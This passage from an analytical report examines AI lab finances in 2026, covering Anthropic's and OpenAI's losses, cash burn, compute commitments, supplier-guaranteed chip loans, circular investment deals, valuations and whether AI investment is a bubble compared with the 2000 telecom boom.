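Anthropic's headline loss for the third quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of it was an accounting charge. The company had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As its valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it owed, and it had to record the increase as a loss. If a $100 note entitles its holder to shares now worth $300, the company records a $200 loss without paying anyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue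 but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported that such charges made up $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss over nine months.

Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they paid out in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a net outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion.

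OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion was larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding. OpenAI books some partner sales net, which makes its operating margin look worse than it would under Anthropic's method. Increasing OpenAI's revenue by 40% to adjust for this would change the margin from −109% to about −78%, but the dollar loss would stay the same.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, meaning it will pay out that much more cash than it takes in. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), that is about 80% above an earlier forecast, which must have been around $25 billion. In January, Sevilla and colleagues compared OpenAI to Uber, which ran up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. OpenAI expects to burn more than that in 2026 alone, though cash burn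 and accounting losses are not quite the same.

For 2027 OpenAI forecasts another $40 billion of cash burn, with revenue tripling from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If it starts the year near the run rate of roughly $50 billion that it reported for the end of September, it would have to raise that rate about 3.8-fold during 2027, to some $190 billion, to take in $105 billion. If the run rate stayed at $50 billion, revenue would be $55 billion below the forecast. OpenAI would save some inference costs, but its cash burn could still be more than double the forecast.

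### If compute keeps growing faster than revenue

Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling every year and OpenAI's is tripling, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or about $40 billion annualized. Its annualized revenue that quarter was $68 billion.

As a stress test, suppose Anthropic's revenue triples every year while its compute spending keeps quadrupling. The two labs' combined revenue has at least tripled every year since 2023. In this scenario, the ratio of Anthropic's compute spending to its revenue would rise by a third each year.

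| Years from the third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $68 billion | $40 billion |
| 1 | $204 billion | $160 billion |
| 2 | $612 billion | $640 billion |
| 3 | $1.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| 4 | $5.5 trillion | $10.2 trillion |

Compute spending passes revenue after

t = ln(68 / 40) / ln(4 / 3) ≈ 1.84

years, around the middle of 2028. Operating losses would start much sooner. Anthropic's other costs, without the donation charge, took about a third of its third-quarter revenue. If they still did, compute would push the company into a lasting loss within about five months. By 2030 it would be spending nearly a tenth of today's world output on compute.

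This is not a forecast, and so far revenue has grown faster than compute spending. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 13 times what it was a year earlier, while its compute spending was 4.3 times as high. Each chip is also serving more customers. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If a lab's revenue falls short, it can train a smaller model next time, unless it has already signed a contract for the computing capacity.

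### What the labs have promised to spend

At the start of November, Anthropic had about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $121.3 billion of that was for Google's cloud, up from $114.5 billion in the filing a week earlier. Customers had committed to pay Anthropic only $13.8 billion.

The payments are spread over almost two decades. About $70 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September, roughly equal to Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. A total of about $447.5 billion is due before 2031, and most of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

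Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, consisting of cash, short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit. Its stock-market listing in November raised more than $100 billion. Together these would cover over half of what it owes before 2031 and leave about $200 billion to pay, or $47 billion a year. With other costs at a third of revenue, Anthropic would need about $71 billion of revenue a year to cover the remainder, which is less than its October run rate of $81 billion.

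So Anthropic could meet its existing commitments to the end of 2030 without growing, provided that its customers stayed and it bought no more compute. Neither condition is safe to assume. Kahn stresses how easily customers can leave, and if revenue fell to $40 billion a year, Anthropic would be almost $90 billion short by the same calculation. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has ordered. Its commitments for the next year are only about 1.75 times its current annual spending, so growing fourfold again would take many more contracts.

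In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. In a July presentation, it put compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to a Financial Times report covered in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Some of the increase may come from counting infrastructure as well as compute. In the same presentation, OpenAI projected that its revenue would reach $350 billion in 2030 and that it would burn $278 billion in cash over the five years, down from $305 billion in a May projection.

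These plans assume much slower growth than in the stress test. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Spending would then have to grow about 1.6-fold a year to total $856 billion by 2030. If OpenAI hits its $105 billion revenue forecast for 2027, revenue would have to grow about 1.5-fold a year after that. But at that steady rate of spending growth, compute would cost about $365 billion in 2030, more than that year's revenue. Either spending is due to level off earlier or, as Stan suggests, partners will finance much of it.

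The cash-burn projection already looks out of date. If OpenAI burns a total of $85 billion in 2026 and 2027, the projected total of $278 billion would leave $193 billion for 2028 through 2030, an average of about $64 billion a year. OpenAI would then be burning cash faster in 2028 than in 2026, with about 4.5 times the revenue.

### Taking a larger share of the world's compute

Lenders may allow the labs to keep expanding for a while. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, partly because suppliers have been willing to guarantee the debt. The labs face a physical limit later, once they are using most of the chips that exist.

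*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest served Google, Meta, smaller developers and uses such as recommending videos. The two labs can therefore increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by outbidding other users. Anthropic, for example, rents all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

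Suppose the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total supply triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Epoch AI more recently estimated that the computing power of newly sold chips grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If total supply grew at that rate, the labs would reach 80% in about three years.

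After that, the labs' compute could grow no faster than the world's, which depends on total capital expenditure, the money that companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers. Epoch AI calculates that this spending would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth in compute, even with chips steadily improving. Capital expenditure on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and the largest cloud companies have been raising theirs by about 70% a year. If total spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

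AI progress could continue even if capital expenditure stayed flat. The world would still add new and better chips every year, and the labs could keep training models with the compute they had. Their revenue would then have to come from using that compute better.

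## Is the investment in AI a bubble?

In a bubble, people pay prices or build capacity that later earnings cannot justify. Some critics of the AI boom say that investors have overvalued the labs, and others say that the industry is building more data centers than customers will ever pay to use. Either claim could be true without the other. A glut of computing power would ruin some chip owners but lower costs for any lab that rents by the month. Anthropic would benefit less than most labs because it has already committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases.

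### The $600 billion question

David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, gave the overbuilding claim its best-known form in 2024. In Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*, he estimated how much revenue AI would have to earn to justify a year of chip purchases:

revenue needed = Nvidia's yearly chip sales × 2 × 2.

Nvidia's sales were then heading for about $150 billion a year. Cahn doubled that figure because chips make up only half the cost of a data center, with buildings, energy and backup generators making up the rest. He doubled it again to leave a 50% gross margin for the company that buys the computing power and sells AI services, which gave $600 billion as the revenue needed to justify the spending. Even after crediting the large technology companies with tens of billions in AI revenue that they had not yet shown, he found a gap of $500 billion. OpenAI, which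 earned most of the actual revenue, was making $3.4 billion a year.

Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data center products in the quarter to October 25, 2026, or $430 billion annualized. Doubling that once gives $861 billion. Goldman Sachs estimates AI capital expenditure at $765 billion for 2026, but its estimate also starts from Nvidia's sales, so it only weakly confirms the $861 billion figure. Doubling again gives $1.72 trillion. The industry's AI revenue was about $175 billion a year in June, and would have reached roughly $250 billion a year by the end of October if it had grown as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

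Cahn's gap has about tripled, to $1.5 trillion, but it has shrunk as a share of the required revenue. OpenAI alone earned 0.6% of that revenue in 2024 and earns 2.9% now. The formula leaves out chips from Google and other designers, which makes the requirement too low, but it also includes chips used to rank videos and advertisements rather than to run AI products, which makes it too high.

The main objection is that a data center earns money for several years, so one year's revenue doesn't have to cover one year's construction. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* spreads $690 billion of spending by the largest cloud companies over about five years and gets a yearly cost of $115 billion to $140 billion, before interest, power and operations. But that figure leaves out the cost of chips bought in earlier years. Cahn also argues that chips lose value quickly. He expected Nvidia's B100 to perform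 2.5 times as well as its predecessor for 25% more money. Each unit of computing would then cost half as much, and owners of the older chip would have to cut their prices to compete.

The table below applies Cahn's formula year by year, spreading each year's spending over three or five years. It assumes that spending doubled annually up to 2026, then grows 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028, and stays flat in 2029. The 2027 and 2028 growth rates are Goldman's forecasts for the largest cloud companies, as reported in IEEE Techblog's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure*, a post written with heavy use of ChatGPT.

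| Year | Revenue needed if chips last five years | Revenue needed if chips last three years | AI revenue if it doubles yearly | AI revenue if it grows 2.5-fold yearly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $0.25 trillion | $0.25 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.2 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
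| 2029 | $2.2 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $3.9 trillion |

If revenue grows 2.5-fold a year, near the two labs' recent pace, it would cover the cost by 2029 even with short-lived chips. Doubling every year would fall slightly short, and growth of 50% a year would leave revenue at about $0.8 trillion. The construction boom therefore depends on roughly three more years of growth close to today's rate. IEEE Techblog cites similar estimates from other analysts, who say the industry needs $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of additional yearly AI revenue by 2030.

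In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, accused the large cloud companies of exaggerating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over five or six years, when he thought the chips would be useful for two or three. Suppose a company buys $60 billion of chips. If it spreads the cost over six years instead of three, it records $10 billion a year instead of $20 billion, so its early profits look $10 billion a year higher. Burry estimated that the companies would understate their costs by a total of $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

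So far, old chips have kept their value better than Burry or Cahn expected. Cahn wrote in 2024 that the chip shortage was essentially over, yet in 2026 Anthropic paid a premium for compute at short notice and rented all of Colossus 1, a data center that xAI opened in 2024. But that is only two years of evidence, and older chips may lose their value quickly once capacity is no longer scarce. Construction delays help keep it scarce, and in *AI in 2026*, Cahn (2025) predicted both delays and faster adoption for that year.

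### How a chip supplier guarantees a loan

Much of the money for this construction is borrowed, and suppliers increasingly stand behind the loans. Epoch AI has traced one such arrangement, $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of Google-designed chips that Anthropic will use. It works as follows:

1. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo lend money to a company created for this deal alone.
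2. That company buys racks of chips in about 16 stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.
5. If the sale does not raise enough, Broadcom repays most lenders' remaining losses, up to a reported $29 billion.

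The debt has three layers, or tranches. Broadcom's guarantee covers the two senior tranches, of $6 billion and $24 billion, which the borrower must repay first. The larger one pays 5.75% interest. The junior tranche, of $4.5 billion, has no guarantee, is repaid last and pays 8.5%.

Suppose Anthropic defaulted while all the debt was outstanding, and the racks sold for $10 billion. The senior lenders would receive the $10 billion plus $20 billion from Broadcom, and the junior lenders would get nothing. If the racks were worthless, Broadcom would pay its full $29 billion and even the senior lenders would lose $1 billion.

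The gap of 2.75 percentage points between the two rates comes to $660 million a year on the $24 billion tranche. Epoch AI points out that this figure overstates the guarantee's value, because senior lenders would accept a lower rate just for being repaid first. The junior tranche is better evidence about Anthropic itself, because investors put up $4.5 billion with only the lease and some used chips to rely on, when Anthropic's revenue was much smaller.

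Google has made a similar promise for five data centers that will house Anthropic's chips. The developers of these data centers borrowed about $15.2 billion against future rent from Fluidstack, which will sublease the space to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the loss.

These guarantees move risk from lenders to suppliers with longer track records and more varied income. But the suppliers would probably have to pay at a bad time. If Anthropic could not cover its lease, demand for AI would probably have fallen, so used chips would sell for little and Broadcom would be selling fewer new ones. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way through 2028, which would cost close to $700 billion at the first deal's price per gigawatt.

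### Circular deals

In a circular deal, a supplier buys shares in an AI lab, and the lab buys the supplier's products. Nvidia and OpenAI announced the most famous one in September 2025, when Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. By February 2026 they had replaced that plan with a $30 billion share purchase that didn't depend on installation. OpenAI still planned to use several gigawatts of Nvidia's hardware.

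Alongside its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). All of them make chips or rent out computing power. They paid the same $83 a share as the public and got no voting rights. The $26 billion is more than a third of the roughly $70 billion that Anthropic has to pay under its compute contracts over the next year.

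When Nvidia invests in a lab that buys its chips, it gives up less cash than it seems to. Its gross margin is about 75%, so if it invests $30 and the lab spends that $30 on its chips, Nvidia gets the cash back and has spent only about $7.50 making them. It reports $30 of sales and owns $30 of shares. Nvidia has in effect exchanged chips for shares, so it loses the chips if the shares become worthless.

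A supplier's investment in a lab inflates demand if the lab could not have raised the money elsewhere, or if it buys chips that its customers do not need. If outside customers pay enough to cover the chips' cost, the investment has only moved some of the risk to the supplier. A supplier can also inflate valuations by paying more for shares than an independent investor would. That seems unlikely at Anthropic's listing, where the public bought $93.5 billion of shares at the same price.

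Circular deals are too small to explain most chip sales. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI is about 7% of Nvidia's data center revenue for one year. But Nvidia has many other investments, and IEEE Techblog cites a count by the data company PitchBook of 296 Nvidia venture deals since 2023. It also reports that a separate $500 billion plan by Wall Street firms to finance Nvidia's customers had not produced any money by mid-November. American regulators are also examining Nvidia's accounts. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. Reporters have not established its focus, so it is not yet evidence about circular deals.

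### What the valuations assume

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue or run rate. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. Its listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in a funding round, but it had completed only the first $11 billion of the round by November, The Straits Times reported.

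| Valuation | Revenue measure | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February, $380 billion | $14 billion run rate, gross | 27 |
| Anthropic, May, $965 billion | $47 billion run rate, gross | 21 |
| Anthropic, November listing, $1.5 trillion | $81 billion October run rate, gross | 19 |
| Anthropic, November listing, $1.5 trillion | $68 billion, third-quarter recognized revenue annualized, gross | 22 |
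| OpenAI, current round, $1.25 trillion | $50 billion run rate, partly net | 25 |
| OpenAI, current round, $1.25 trillion | about $70 billion run rate, converted to gross | 18 |

Anthropic's valuation rose about fourfold between February and November, while its revenue run rate rose almost sixfold. Investors were therefore paying less for each dollar of revenue, which is unlike a typical bubble, although that price should fall anyway when growth slows. OpenAI looks more expensive than Anthropic relative to the revenue it reports, but about the same when both companies' revenue is counted gross.

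At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would have to be worth $2.4 trillion in five years to give investors a return of 10% a year. If it then trades at 25 times its profit, it would have to earn about $97 billion a year. With a net margin of 25%, that takes $387 billion of revenue, nearly five times the October run rate, or growth of 37% a year. With a margin of 15%, it takes $644 billion and growth of 51% a year. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone, so the growth looks attainable, but the company still made an operating loss. The same calculation for OpenAI gives $322 billion of revenue at a 25% margin. OpenAI projects $350 billion for 2030, so its investors need it to nearly meet that projection and become very profitable.

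Investors have been unsure what Anthropic is worth. Two days before its IPO, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave a range of $70 to $78 a share. The shares sold at $83, and Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported a first trade at $111.50. They fell to about $82 within a week and were above $110 again on December 1, around the time the company joined a large stock index. That rise increased Anthropic's value by about $500 billion, or a third, in a week.

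### Are the customers spending their own money?

Defenders of the boom point out that the labs' revenue comes from outside customers. Anthropic recognized $33.2 billion in revenue in nine months, more than its suppliers invested at the listing. Businesses that keep spending more presumably get some value from it.

Ed Zitron, who doubted Anthropic's run rate, made a better argument in his 2024 essay *The Subprime AI Crisis*. He argued that the labs sold their models below cost to software startups funded by investors, and that those startups would lose their customers or close once the labs had to charge full price. Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit counts against the claim that every lab sells at a loss, and prices have fallen since the essay. OpenAI's losses fit his argument better. Nobody outside the labs can say how much of their revenue comes from startups that depend on new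 investment. Five customers supply a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

Those who defend the investment also cite the shortage of compute, since companies do not pay extra for something in surplus. But AI labs are among the main buyers, and they are spending investors' money as well as customers'. If investors stopped funding them, part of the shortage would disappear.

Exponential View, the research firm that estimated industry revenue, proposed five indicators of a bubble in 2025: AI investment relative to the economy, investment relative to AI revenue, revenue growth, valuations relative to earnings, and the quality of funding. It concluded then that AI was a boom and not yet a bubble. Today's figures are mixed. The labs' combined run rate is doubling about every eight to ten months, but the industry is spending over three dollars on data centers for each dollar of AI revenue, and the funding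 has become harder to follow.

Officials worry most about how AI investment is financed. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is now more likely to spread. According to Bank figures in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, and their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank does not claim that AI is a bubble. It also found that November's sharp falls in share prices did little damage to other markets, even though Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion of value in a week.

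Falling share prices do not settle whether AI investment is a bubble either. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes an earlier drop that month to voters backing limits on data centers, which would leave less capacity rather than more. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in October 2025 that even a large fall would not prove AI shares had been overpriced, because a reasonable bet can still lose.

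### The comparison with telecom in 2000

Skeptics often compare AI with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent money to their own customers to buy equipment. By 2000, Lucent, the largest American supplier, had promised about $8.1 billion of such financing, nearly a quarter of its yearly revenue. One borrower, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001 and left Lucent with heavy losses. Broadcom has a $29 billion exposure to Anthropic's chips from a single deal, equal to about 45% of Broadcom's 2025 revenue. However, Broadcom has grown since then and would owe the money only after a default.

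Telecom companies had also overestimated demand. Many repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing almost 13-fold a year, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed that it was doubling about once a year. Carriers had laid so much fiber-optic cable that by the early 2000s they were using perhaps 5% of it.

AI looks much healthier than telecom did in two respects: AI chips are in heavy use today, and Anthropic's filing confirms the growth it had announced. But AI companies are ordering far ahead, as telecom companies did. Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling every year, while the two labs' combined revenue run rate has recently grown less than threefold a year and OpenAI's has stopped growing. If spending kept outgrowing revenue this much for several years, a great deal of capacity would go unused.

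A surplus of AI infrastructure would also be less useful later than the surplus of fiber was. Fiber from 2000 was still good a decade later, when video and smartphones created demand for it, and new owners had bought much of it cheaply. Buildings and power connections for AI could be reused in the same way, but the chips, which account for half the cost by Cahn's estimate, would be obsolete long before a decade had passed.
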